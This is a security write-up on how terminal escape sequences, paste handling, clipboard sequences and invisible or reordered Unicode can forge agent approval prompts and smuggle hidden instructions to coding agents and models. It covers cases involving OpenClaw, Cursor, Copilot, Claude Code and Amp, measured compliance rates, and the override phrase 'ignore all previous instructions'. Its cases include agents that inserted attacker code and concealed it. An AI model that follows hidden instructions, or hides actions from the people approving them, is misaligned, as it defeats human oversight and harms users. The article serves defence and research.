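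The advisory establishes that a tool could forge part of the display. It doesn't report that any tool ran without the user's consent, and the public records don't describe anyone approving a harmful action because of a forged title. The user still decided whether a call went ahead, but the prompt is meant to inform that decision. A user who read a forged prompt carefully could have been worse off than one who distrusted all prompts and rejected the call. Neither score includes the damage that a mistaken approval might do.

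The permission log contained the same titles, so anyone who displayed it in a terminal to check what the user had approved might see the same forged text.

### The first fixed version

The records give three different versions as the first one with the fix:

- VulnCheck, the text of the advisory and the CVE record in GCVE (2026) give 2026.3.25.
- The machine-readable part of the same advisory gives 2026.3.28.
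- OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), a record that software generated from the CVE entry, gives 2026.3.24 in one field and lists that version as affected in another.

The last of these is wrong, because the advisory reports confirming the flaw in 2026.3.24. At that point the fix existed only in OpenClaw's development code, and 2026.3.24 was the newest version on npm, the registry users install it from. The number 2026.3.25 was therefore a prediction about the next release.

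No such release seems to have followed. realvco's *OpenClaw Release Notes* lists nothing between 2026.3.24, on March 25, and 2026.3.28, on March 29. This third-party list could have gaps, but the advisory's machine-readable range is consistent with it, and NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.3.28* confirms that the later version reached npm. The first fixed release was almost certainly 2026.3.28.

The disagreement between 2026.3.25 and 2026.3.28 doesn't matter for most users, since nobody could install a version in between. The number 2026.3.24 is more dangerous, because a scanner relying on it would pass a vulnerable copy. The release notes for 2026.3.28 don't mention the flaw, so users who read them saw no security reason to update.

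### Logs that outsiders can write to

Forged text was a problem in ordinary logs long before agents kept permission logs. *Weaponizing Plain Text*, a 2023 conference talk by STÖK, describes the problem most fully. Administrators, developers and security incident investigators rely on logs to find out what happened, but outsiders supply much of the text.

In the basic demonstration, STÖK requested a page that didn't exist from a web server, with an escape sequence encoded in the address. The server wrote the address to its error log, and anyone who displayed the log through Docker, a program for running containers, saw coloured text. In other examples, an advertisement for ransomware appeared inside a log file, and an entry cleared the screen whenever someone displayed the log.

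Text editors such as Vim and nano show control characters in a log file as visible symbols, but the usual tools for printing or searching a log, including `cat`, `grep` and `tail`, pass them to the terminal.

Testing for the flaw from outside is unreliable. A server may repeat the raw sequence in an error page without logging it, or it may return an error page with no details, so the tester can't tell what it logged. STÖK told testers that they need access to the logs.

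STÖK presented the problem as an old one. In January 2010, Giovanni Pellerano, Alessandro Tanasi and Francesco Ongaro reported escape sequences in the logs of ten web servers, including nginx and Varnish. STÖK marked that case as fixed, but other programs have had the same flaw since.

Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, had a log injection flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-55193). The part of Rails that handles databases could write the ID of a requested record to the log without escaping it. That ID is commonly part of a web address, so a visitor could often put escape sequences in it, and these could reach the terminal of a developer watching the log.

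### The monitored program writes the report

Inspektor Gadget, a tool for watching what programs do inside containers, had a flaw closer to the one in OpenClaw. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences* includes the advisory, CVE-2026-25996. When run interactively, the tool prints events in columns, and before version 0.49.1 it didn't sanitize the text in them. Some of that text, such as the names of opened files, came from the container it was watching.

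In the published demonstration, a program in a container read the file where Linux keeps its users' encrypted passwords, and Inspektor Gadget correctly printed a line about it. The program then caused another event, whose text made the terminal go back and overwrite that line with one naming a harmless settings file. This hid the access from the operator, who was watching for it. Inspektor Gadget's JSON output was already sanitized, so the flaw affected only the human-readable output.

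An approval prompt has the same weakness if the tool that needs approval also supplies the description. Sanitizing the description keeps it in its own place on the screen, so it can't rewrite the rest of the prompt. The description still can't be fully trusted because it can be false.

The third comparison involves messages people write in Mattermost, a chat system for organisations that administrators can manage with a command-line tool called mmctl. Before the fix for CVE-2026-3108 in March 2026, mmctl printed the text of users' posts unchanged. GCVE's copy of the advisory lists screen manipulation, fake prompts and clipboard hijacking as possible effects. An attacker needed an account on the chat server, which any employee of a large organisation may have, and an administrator had to display the post with mmctl. The flaw affected four release series and is fixed in versions 11.4.1, 11.3.2,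 11.2.3 and 10.11.11.

In all three cases someone else's text could change what an operator saw, but the official assessments differ widely:

| Program | Attacker needs an account | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No | No loss | Low loss | No loss | Medium |
| Inspektor Gadget | No | No loss | Low loss | No loss | Medium |
| mmctl | Yes | High loss | High loss | High loss | High |

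For OpenClaw and Inspektor Gadget, the assessors appear to have counted only the false text on the screen. The rating for mmctl makes sense only if they also counted what might follow, such as an administrator answering a fake prompt or pasting a command that the attacker had put on the clipboard. A forged title could do just as much harm if it leads a user to approve a harmful command, so the medium rating is a poor reason to delay updating OpenClaw.

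Removing escape sequences doesn't fully protect prompts and logs, because an ordinary newline can start a fake entry. LangChain makes software for building agents, and the documentation for its *sanitize control chars* function warns that untrusted strings can inject "fake lines into logs and prompts". By default, the function replaces newlines and the other control characters with spaces. G-Research advised command-line developers to leave tabs and newlines alone. That suits a command's output, which may run to many lines, but a tool's title or a log entry usually needs only one.

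### The weakness class CWE-150

The records for OpenClaw, mmctl and Inspektor Gadget all list the flaw under CWE-150, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. CWE-150 covers programs that pass input to another component without neutralizing anything that component might treat as an escape, meta or control sequence. In these three cases, the other component is the terminal.

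GCVE's 156 entries include flaws that don't involve a terminal, because the definition doesn't require one. In one entry, an attacker could log in to CyberPower's power-management software as an administrator by adding a non-printable character to a default username. Another entry is for a tool that writes Python code from a description of a web service, and a malicious description could make it write the attacker's code.

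The class also includes both faults in terminals and faults in the programs that print to them. For example, it covers the 2003 xterm window-title flaw, which required a change to the emulator, and the mmctl flaw, which required a change to the program that printed the text. The total can also miss terminal flaws, because whoever files a record chooses its class. OpenClaw's flaw, for instance, has two classes in GitHub's advisory but only one in VulnCheck's.

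## Bracketed paste and clipboard writes

The mmctl flaw could put an attacker's command on an administrator's clipboard, where it does nothing until somebody pastes it. If they paste it into a terminal, the outcome depends on the emulator and the shell, which must both support bracketed paste for the shell to recognize the text as pasted.

Without bracketed paste, the emulator sends pasted text as if the user had typed it, only much faster (PuTTY manual, *Disabling bracketed paste mode*). A newline in the text acts as Enter, so the shell runs whatever comes before it.

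Bracketed paste prevents this in three steps:

1. Before showing its prompt, the shell sends an escape sequence that asks the emulator for the mode. It turns the mode off again before running a command, which is why Evans saw two such sequences around the output of `ls`.
2. When the user pastes, the emulator sends an opening marker, then the text, then a closing marker.
3. The shell's line editor, the part that handles typing at the prompt, inserts everything between the markers as plain text and waits for the user to press Enter.

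### The same two lines with the mode off and on

Suppose a user pastes two lines, `echo one` and `echo two`, each ending in a newline. With bracketed paste off, the shell treats the first newline as Enter and prints "one", then does the same with the second line and prints "two". Both commands run before the user can read them at the prompt. If the second line had no newline, it would stay at the prompt, but the first would still have run.

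With bracketed paste on, both lines appear at the prompt without running. In zsh, the newline between them appears as an ordinary line break until the user presses Enter, according to the release notes quoted in *counterintuitive behavior of zle_bracketed_paste* (Backes, 2017). Bash also highlights the pasted text by default. The user can then run both lines by pressing Enter once, or delete them.

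The terminal emulator's paste function adds the markers. If a harness sends the same two lines to a live terminal without them, the shell runs each line as it arrives, even with bracketed paste mode on.

Text pasted with bracketed paste off can also lose its tabs, because bash normally treats Tab as a command to complete a file name. Chet Ramey maintains bash and Readline, the line editor that bash shares with many other programs. In *Bracketed paste causes readline() to return multiple lines* (2024), he wrote that security was one reason for supporting the mode but not the primary one. Based on the questions he used to receive, he thought the greater benefit was that pasted text arrives intact.

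His correspondent was looking into a calculator program that had stopped handling multi-line pastes properly because it expected one line at a time from Readline and now received several at once. Ramey replied that Readline had always been able to return text containing newlines, and that a program that misbehaves when it gets such text has a bug.

### Programs that don't ask for the mode

Bracketed paste mode has no effect unless the program running in the terminal requests it, and for years bash didn't. In April 2013, a user asked the developers of GNOME Terminal, a common Linux terminal emulator, to protect people from hostile pastes. Christian Persch, one of the developers, searched bash's source code and found no mention of bracketed paste.

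Zsh turned bracketed paste on by default in September 2015. Stephenson (2015), in *zsh 5.1 released*, called pasting "safer" because the user now has to press Return to run the text. Bash added support in version 4.4 but left it off by default until version 5.1, as Ramey confirmed in 2021. LWN's *A look at terminal emulators, part 1* (2018) reports tests of xterm and GNOME Terminal on two Linux distributions. Neither terminal stopped the attacks unless the shell had the mode on, which was not yet the default in Bash. The article argues that protection shouldn't depend on each application.

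The current manual, GNU's *8.3.1 Readline Init File Syntax*, lists bracketed paste as on by default. But according to the change log for Bash 5.1, the shell doesn't request the mode if the terminal's name is unknown or "dumb", the traditional name for a terminal with almost no features.

Other programs that read typed input may still not request bracketed paste mode, so some terminal emulators warn the user before pasting text that contains a newline into them.

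### Pastes that contain the closing marker

Persch also saw that the mode wouldn't be enough by itself, because the pasted text could contain the closing marker. If the emulator sends the clipboard text unchanged, the shell ends the paste at that marker and treats the rest of the text, including any newlines, as typed input.

The security researcher Jann Horn published a web page that demonstrated this. KDE's *security* (2018), a bug report, confirms that the Konsole emulator had the flaw five years after Persch's warning.

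PuTTY fixed this the same month. *Sanitise control characters from paste data by default* (Tatham, 2018) prevents a paste from including the closing marker and removes most control characters. Tatham, PuTTY's main developer, hoped nobody was relying on bracketed paste as a key part of their security, but he made the change anyway because it was easy and he couldn't imagine a sensible reason to bracket only part of a paste.

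PuTTY 0.72 then broke bracketed paste mode in a different way. It could send both markers before the pasted text, so the shell treated the text as typed. PuTTY's developers classed this as a vulnerability, CVE-2019-17068, because some programs might rely on the markers to block a malicious paste. Tatham (2019) announced the fix in *PuTTY 0.73 is released* on September 29.

Mintty had a bracketed-paste flaw before version 3.4.7. The one-sentence description in OSV's *CVE-2021-31701* (2021) states only that mintty "mishandles" the mode. The severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is based on the assumption that an attack needs no action from the user, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw in pasting, since the user normally does the pasting.

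The closing-marker flaw was still being reported more than a decade after Persch described it. Mass (2025) reported it in st, a deliberately minimal emulator, in *Hardening bracketed paste mode*. Davis (2026) reported it in tmux, in *paste-buffer writes raw escape sequences to pty, bypassing bracketed paste*. Tmux has its own store of copied text, and it put markers around that text without checking the text itself.

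Tmux's maintainer, Nicholas Marriott, replied that he was "not particularly convinced" but supposed that nobody had a genuine reason to paste the marker. He sent a patch 34 minutes after the report. It turns the escape character into visible text, with an option to paste the raw version. Marriott doubted that tmux could practically do the same for text pasted from the emulator it runs in, so tmux users still depend on that emulator's filter for those pastes.

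Davis listed xterm, kitty, WezTerm, PuTTY, mintty and GNOME Terminal's underlying library among the terminals that now sanitize pastes. He also cited CVE-2019-17068 as an earlier case of the same flaw, but PuTTY's record describes a different one, the misplaced markers.

### Other control characters in a paste

Some pastes can run a command even when the closing marker is blocked. A pasted Ctrl-C, for example, can have the same effect as pressing the keys. Leadbeater warned in October 2023 that some implementations of bracketed paste let such characters through. With xterm 384 and the fish shell, he found that a paste could apparently run a command without the user pressing Enter.

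Ghostty had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-26982, until March 2026. Its developers tested four shells for the advisory, mitchellh (2026), *Arbitrary command execution via control characters in paste and drag-and-drop operations*. Bash and zsh were vulnerable. Fish and Nu resisted the attack, but the advisory does not call them safe. Fish was the vulnerable shell in Leadbeater's test, so a user can't judge the risk from the shell alone.

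NVD's *CVE-2026-26982 Detail* (2026) notes that most graphical programs don't show control characters, so even careful users may not notice them before pasting. In version 1.3.0, Ghostty (2026) began replacing unsafe control characters in pasted text with spaces, as xterm does. Newlines still go through if the receiving program has enabled bracketed paste; otherwise, Ghostty prompts the user to confirm.

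That confirmation didn't count a carriage return as a line ending, so a paste containing one could run a command without a warning in a program without bracketed paste. On macOS, text that the user dragged into the window skipped the protection. Ghostty's notes for version 1.4.0, reprinted in Releasebot's *Ghostty Release Notes* (2026), announced fixes for both problems on October 27.

Emulators also differ in which pasted characters they treat as unsafe. PuTTY (2018) allows carriage return, newline, tab, backspace and delete, which its developers described as xterm's behaviour at the time. By May 2025, according to a reply to Mass, xterm's default list of blocked characters included backspace and delete. The list also has an entry named after `stty`, the command that sets special keys such as Ctrl-C. Tatham made PuTTY's filter optional because he saw no clear line between acceptable and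 unacceptable pastes. He sometimes pasted control sequences on purpose to automate a program.

| Program | What it does by default | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| bash | Requests bracketed paste, except on "dumb" or unknown terminals | Since 5.1 |
| zsh | Requests bracketed paste | Since 5.1 |
| xterm | Replaces escape, backspace, delete and some other control characters, mostly with spaces | May 2025 |
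| Windows Terminal | Removes control characters other than white space, and asks before pasting newlines if bracketed paste is off | October 2023 |
| Ghostty | Replaces unsafe control characters with spaces, and asks before pasting newlines if bracketed paste is off | Since 1.3.0 |
| PuTTY | Removes all but five control characters | Since 0.71 |
| rxvt-unicode | Asks before pasting control characters, with a choice of removing or keeping them | October 2023 |

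The entries for Windows Terminal and rxvt-unicode come from Leadbeater, who named both as terminals that get this right. Earlier, in 2018, an LWN reader tested three emulators. GNOME Terminal and xterm filtered a pasted control character, but rxvt-unicode let it through and a hidden command ran.

### Web pages that alter copied text

A web page can put text on the clipboard that differs from what the user selected, so someone who copies a one-line command from a tutorial may paste something else. Horn's page also demonstrated this. PuTTY's developers warned that their filter doesn't prevent it, because a harmful command doesn't have to contain control characters. Tatham gave the example of a command that deletes files.

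Bracketed paste gives the user a chance to read the text before running it. It doesn't protect a user who presses Enter out of habit, or one who can't see the difference because the command contains look-alike characters.

In October 2023 a researcher using the name Turistu reported that Firefox on X11, the older of the two main display systems on Linux, let any page replace the text a user was about to paste, at any time. Turistu thought that terminals already blocked most of the danger to shells, but wanted Firefox fixed because many other programs also read the clipboard. Leadbeater answered that some terminals were still vulnerable, and that protecting the shell was the terminal's job because hostile text can reach the clipboard in many ways. He thought Firefox could help, but fixing it would leave the other ways open, including one through the terminal itself.

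### Clipboard access from terminal output

Programs use the OSC 52 sequence to write to and read from the user's clipboard. To write, a program prints the sequence with the new text encoded in base64, and the emulator puts the decoded text on the clipboard. To read, the program prints the sequence with a question mark in place of the text, and the emulator sends the clipboard's contents back through the shell's input, as it does with other replies.

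This is useful over SSH, where a program on the remote machine has no other access to the local clipboard. According to terminfo-dev, a reference site on terminal features, a person can copy text in an editor on a server and paste it into an email on their own computer without extra software.

Reading the clipboard is more dangerous than writing to it, because people copy passwords and access keys. Leadbeater found in his audit that xterm allowed both by default, although Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD had turned them off in their own versions. An attacker who controlled a server could watch the clipboard of anyone logged in to it from an xterm with both turned on. Few other terminal emulators supported reading.

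| Emulator | Writing to the clipboard | Reading from it |
|---|---|---|
| xterm, as its developers ship it (2023) | Allowed | Allowed |
| xterm on Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD (2023) | Off | Off |
| Konsole (December 2025) | Allowed | Off |
| WezTerm | Allowed | Ignored |
| Ghostty (October 2026) | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Warp (since May 2026) | Off | Off |

According to terminfo-dev's *OSC 52 clipboard write*, iTerm2 asks the user before allowing a clipboard write. The file manager far2l has a built-in terminal with its own clipboard sequence. It permits a read only if the user pressed Ctrl-C or right-clicked within the previous five seconds, according to a participant in KDE's discussion of OSC 52. This check avoids prompting the user for each read.

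Leadbeater considered clipboard writes less of a concern than reads, and most of the emulators in the table reflect that view. sergeyprotserovca (2025) disagreed in *Please make OSC52 support configurable and opt-in*. If a Konsole user logged in to an untrusted server copies something harmless, the server could replace it before the user pastes, and the user would then paste the server's text on their own machine. Leadbeater noted that in most cases clipboard writes also work while the terminal is in the background.

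Language models can also output the sequence. In a 2024 test of his demonstration program, Rehberger got a model's answer to write to the user's clipboard. Most, but not all, of the terminals he tried removed the final newline from the text. If the newline remains, a command can run as soon as the user pastes it.

In the written account, Rehberger doesn't name or count the terminals, or mention whether the shell had bracketed paste on. A shell with the mode on should hold the command at the prompt even if the newline survives. Without these details, a user can't tell from the finding whether a particular setup is safe.

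### Warp and the agent's own output

From April 2021 until its release of May 6, 2026, Warp, a terminal with a built-in AI agent, let any terminal output read or write the clipboard without asking the user. *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* (Pelaseyed, 2026), written for the security company Superagent, describes the flaw. Superagent confirmed it by displaying crafted output in the Mac version and watching the clipboard change. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48725* (2026) lists the severity as 8.1 out of 10. The May 6 release added a setting for OSC 52, the escape sequence that gives output access to the clipboard, and left it off by default.

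Warp handled the sequence as OSC 52 specifies, and the official classification of the flaw is incorrect default permissions. Xterm's developers made the same choice, but Warp also displays what its agent prints. Pelaseyed points out that clipboard sequences can therefore come from the model or from any tool or web page it relays.

After a user copies a command from an agent's answer, later output may replace the clipboard's contents before the user pastes. Pelaseyed advises people who build such tools to require the user's explicit consent for clipboard access and to strip OSC 52 from any output they pass on, especially the sequences that read the clipboard. Stripping OSC 52 stops the silent replacement, but the command in the agent's answer can still be harmful as written.

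Clipboard sequences can also come from the shell. Before version 1.4.0, Ghostty's add-on script for zsh could send any escape sequences in a directory's name, including one that replaced the clipboard. The user only had to enter a directory from an untrusted source, such as a downloaded project, without displaying any of its files. Bash was less affected.

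## Unicode characters that hide or disguise text

Bracketed paste lets a user read a command before running it, but that helps only if the screen shows the text that the shell will receive. Some characters in Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, can make the displayed text differ from what the shell receives without any escape sequence. They can also mislead people in web pages and code editors.

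Some Unicode characters change the order in which text appears, are invisible, or look like other characters. The table compares what each reader gets. A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens for a language model.

| Mechanism | The screen shows | The shell receives | The tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The text in a different order, if the display follows Unicode's rules for mixed directions | The text in its stored order, with the direction controls | The same as the shell |
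| Invisible characters | Usually nothing | All the hidden characters | All the hidden characters, unless a filter removes them first |
| Look-alikes | A familiar word | A different word | Different characters from those of the familiar word |

In every row, the shell and the model start from the same stored text, and only the user sees something different. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a test of GPT models on altered source code, also tests deletion with the backspace character, but this is an ordinary control character that terminals have always processed.

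### Reordered text

A line of text may mix English, which runs from left to right, with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. Software stores the characters in reading order, then uses rules called the Bidirectional Algorithm to decide where to draw each one. The rules don't always produce the order the writer wants, so Unicode has invisible controls that force a direction. If a pair of these controls marks the letters "abc" as right-to-left, the screen shows "cba". Other controls make a group of characters move as a block, and a writer can nest them to put the parts of a line in almost any order.

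*Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson, first published in 2021, used these controls to make the source code a reviewer sees differ from the code a compiler reads. (A compiler turns source code into a form a computer can run.) Compilers usually reject stray controls in the code itself, but they ignore the contents of comments and accept almost anything in a string (a piece of quoted text). The controls can reorder displayed text across the boundaries of a comment or string, so a control inside a comment can make some of the comment's words appear outside it.

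They describe three ways to exploit this:

- An instruction to leave a function early appears to be part of a comment, but it runs. In their example, a program seems to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but it stops before the subtraction.
- A security check appears to be active, but it is inside a comment and never runs.
- Text that appears to follow a string is really part of it, so a comparison with that string fails.

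An early version of *Trojan Source* has working examples in eight languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The 2023 version adds SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity, and all twelve were vulnerable. The Bash examples, which Boucher and Anderson ran in zsh, matter most for agents that use a shell, because they show that a user can review a shell script line by line and still be wrong about what it will do.

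In October 2021 they also checked how editors and code-hosting websites displayed the examples on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. VS Code showed the deceptive version on all three systems, while IntelliJ made the controls visible. Emacs showed the deceptive version on Windows and Ubuntu but displayed underscores on macOS, so two colleagues using Emacs could see different text in the same file.

Terminals also differ in whether they reorder text. According to notes in PuTTY's source code by Khalifa and Tatham, PuTTY implements the Bidirectional Algorithm and passes Unicode's full test suite for it, so it can display reordered text. An emulator that ignores the algorithm draws everything in stored order, which prevents text from being disguised this way but also displays Hebrew backwards.

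*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) extends the finding to approval prompts, warning that an operator who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen. The argument starts from how compilers treat the controls. The same thing could happen at an approval prompt only if the user's screen reordered the text and the shell accepted the command in its stored order.

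### Responses to Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson began warning vendors on July 25, 2021, and gave them 99 days before publication. They contacted nineteen companies and organisations, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had programmes that pay for reports of flaws, and five of those paid an average of $2,246. Recipients tended to close the report quickly if it didn't resemble a type of flaw they already knew.

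The vendors disagreed about who should fix the problem. The Java team thought code editors should handle it. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, added checks to a separate code checker but left warnings out of the compiler because they would slow it down. Boucher and Anderson wanted the protection in compilers so that it would also cover people who never run a separate checker.

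| Tool | Direction controls, after the report | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning and makes the controls visible | No change reported |
| Bitbucket | Makes the controls visible | No change reported |
| GitLab | Makes the controls visible | Marks possible look-alikes |
| VS Code | Makes the controls visible by default | Marks possible look-alikes by default |
| Emacs | Highlights suspected misuse | No change reported |
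| Rust compiler | Gives an error | Already gave a warning |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default | Rejected the test program |

GitHub also searched more than a billion commits (saved changes to code) from 2021 for direction controls opened but not closed within a comment or string, and found 7,444 matches. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of them to be false positives, such as malformed text in right-to-left languages. A warning system based on this search would still rarely give most developers a false alarm, because fewer than one commit in 130,000 matched. The other 1.2% of matches included code that programmers had used the controls to make hard to read, which isn't always malicious.

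### Unicode Technical Standard 55

In January 2022, *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a working group to provide guidance on the problem. The Unicode Consortium (2023) later announced Unicode Technical Standard 55, the group's final output.

The simplest defence that Boucher and Anderson propose is to ban direction controls from source code. They also propose a milder rule that bans only controls left open at the end of a comment or string. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (version 2, 2024) advises against prohibiting direction controls. One of its examples is a loop that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last. The stored order is the reverse, so the loop never runs. The line contains Hebrew letters but no direction controls, so a ban would not catch it.

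The standard's main remedy is for editors to divide each line into parts, such as names, strings and comments, and keep those parts in order. The Bidirectional Algorithm then applies only within each part. VS Code has worked in nearly this way since version 1.66.

A terminal can't do the same, because it doesn't know which programming language it is displaying, or whether the text is code at all. For code displayed as plain text, such as in compiler messages and diffs, the standard recommends a tool that inserts direction marks into the source so that it appears in the correct order. These marks are invisible, so a harness that strips all invisible characters would bring back the misleading order.

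### Characters that show nothing

Three groups of invisible characters can carry a hidden message:

- Tag characters are a second copy of the printable ASCII characters, in a range that almost no font draws. Each ordinary letter has one tag counterpart.
- Zero-width characters take up no space and control things such as whether neighbouring letters join. A writer can use two of them as 0 and 1, so that eight in a row stand for one letter.
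- Variation selectors choose between versions of the character before them. After an ordinary letter they have no visible effect.

Hidden messages also have uses other than attacks. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes hiding tag characters in assignment briefs to detect answers that students have copied from a chatbot.

Unicode has many more invisible characters than these examples. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) displayed the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found that 130 had no visible effect, though this can change with the software and the surrounding text. The 235 characters don't include Unicode's 256 variation selectors, which belong to neither category.

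Invisible characters still reach the tokenizer. For several of the models compared in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), more than 90% of variation selectors take up four tokens each, probably one per byte, since most selectors are four bytes long. An invisible message can therefore use many input tokens.

In January 2024, Riley Goodside discovered that models can read tag characters. According to Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, he showed that invisible instructions in pasted text could make ChatGPT create an image.

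The method works on tool descriptions too. In Rashidi's tests, only the technique that used tag characters hid text from a human reviewer, and it also got past a filter that looked for suspicious phrases. He repeated the tests with three independently written server libraries and got the same results. He recommends that approval dialogs show users exactly the characters that the model will receive.

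### Rules files and skills

Coding agents such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot also take instructions from rules files, which tell them how to write code in a project. Developers share these files in public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that Karliner's company, Pillar Security, calls the Rules File Backdoor.

Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that appeared to contain only harmless advice about web pages but also held instructions in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent to create a simple page, it added a script from a site that the attacker controlled and, following the hidden instructions, didn't mention the script in its answer. A second demonstration used Copilot.

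| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Pillar reports the attack to Cursor |
| March 6 | Cursor replies that the risk is the users' responsibility |
| March 8 | Cursor keeps to this position after receiving more details |
| March 12 | Pillar reports the attack to GitHub, which replies that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions |
| March 18 | Pillar publishes its account |
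| May 1 | GitHub's website begins to warn about files that contain hidden Unicode text |

GitHub's first reply is partly convincing, since the added script was visible in the finished page and a careful user could have rejected it. But nobody could have found the cause by reading the rules file, and Pillar found that the hidden characters didn't show on the page where GitHub users approve changes either. Karliner doesn't report how many attempts the demonstrations took.

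GitHub (2025) advises users who see the new warning to open the file in an editor that displays hidden characters and check that those characters are necessary. The warning appears only on the website, so a developer who downloads a project and starts an agent in a terminal may never see it.

In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* showed that an agent's skill files can also carry hidden instructions. Rehberger took a security skill from OpenAI's own collection and added an invisible instruction to download and run a script. Claude Code followed the instruction without asking him first, because he had turned on automatic approval for shell commands.

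When he tried again on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether Anthropic had added this defence deliberately, and he found no such protection for skills on claude.ai. A file that Claude Code refuses may therefore still be dangerous there.

In 2025, invisible text could make Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, find a secret in the user's environment variables and send it out in a web address. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw soon after Rehberger reported it on June 14, apparently by sanitizing the input, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*.

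Criminals have used invisible characters against people as well as models. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, mentions GlassWorm, malware whose makers hid code in private-use characters. Unicode leaves these characters for anyone to define, and most fonts show them as blank. An ordinary program can decode such text, so this kind of attack doesn't need a language model. The entry warns that preventive measures can't easily stop the technique because it abuses normal system features. Sourcegraph had an easier task because it only had to clean the text going into its own agent.

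It is unclear how common such attacks are. Nakibly and Babo report that almost all the hidden text in GitHub issues and pull requests is in HTML comments, but their detector looked only for comments there. They checked for invisible Unicode only in README files, the introductory pages of projects. An HTML comment disappears when a website formats the document, but `cat` prints it in full. Tag characters usually stay hidden in both cases.

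### How often models follow hidden instructions

The most detailed measurements come from Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*. He took 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a different answer, such as the word "violet". A 12-character instruction took 12 tag characters or 96 zero-width ones. He gave the questions to five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. The table gives the share of altered questions to which each model gave only the hidden answer:

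| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because it let a model write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out itself. An agent with a shell can nearly always do this, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

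However, these figures greatly overstate the risk from an ordinary hostile document. In three of the four test conditions, the system prompt included a hint that the hidden characters were there, and in two of those it also included decoding instructions. Without any hint, models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they had no tool, and between 0% and 11% when they had one. An attacker who controls only a web page or a file can't write the system prompt, but Graves points out that one who controls a tool's description may be able to put the hint there.

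The hidden instruction was also harmless. A model that agrees to answer "violet" might refuse to run a dangerous command, so even the rates without hints don't measure how often a real attack would work. Adding "ignore all previous instructions" made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rate from 43.7% to 59.6%.

Models from different companies responded to different characters. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters, but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers or training data differ. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2's result is that OpenAI removes tag characters, but not zero-width ones, before the text reaches the model. Embrace The Red reported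 in 2025 that OpenAI removes tag characters, and that Claude, Gemini and Grok models could all read them.

An earlier test without a tool produced much higher rates. Trend Micro, a security company, used garak's probe for tag characters on seven models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 87.5% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 12.5%, and Mixtral 8x7B about 3%. All the published rates are multiples of 1/32, so each model may have faced as few as 32 prompts. Trend Micro sells a filter that reduced every rate to zero.

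These tests used different prompts and models, so their results aren't comparable, but they do show that the success rate depends heavily on the setting. In Graves's test, the hidden text interrupted a trivia question, where a model has no reason to expect an instruction. In Rehberger's demonstration, it was in a skill, which is a file of instructions for the agent. That may be why his attack worked without any explanation of the encoding, although he gives no success rate.

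Graves tested only tag and zero-width characters, so his results don't show how often models would follow instructions hidden in variation selectors. He notes that when a model used the tool to decode a message, the decoding was usually visible in the code it wrote, so a harness could flag that code before running it.

### Look-alike letters in addresses and commands

In July 2000, spammers registered an address that looked like PayPal's but had a capital I in place of the final lowercase L. Unicode has many more pairs of characters that look alike. The Cyrillic letter that sounds like "s" looks the same as a Latin "c" in most fonts, but it has a different number, so computers treat it as a different letter.

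Web addresses with non-Latin letters have a second form in plain ASCII, which begins with "xn--". According to UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey · Chapter 8*, browsers may show that form when an address mixes scripts, which reveals a single Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin name. A name written entirely in Cyrillic letters doesn't mix scripts, so this rule alone would not expose it. Some browsers also use lists of similar-looking characters or display a warning.

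Downloading a file from the shell bypasses the browser's checks. The shell passes the address to the download program, which contacts the server at that exact name. If an agent asks for approval to run such a command, the user may see an address that looks trusted and approve a connection to an attacker's server.

Look-alike letters in the name of a command are usually less dangerous. If someone types `cat` with a Cyrillic first letter, the shell looks for a command with that exact name and, on an ordinary system, doesn't find one. The attack works only if the attacker has already supplied a command with that name.

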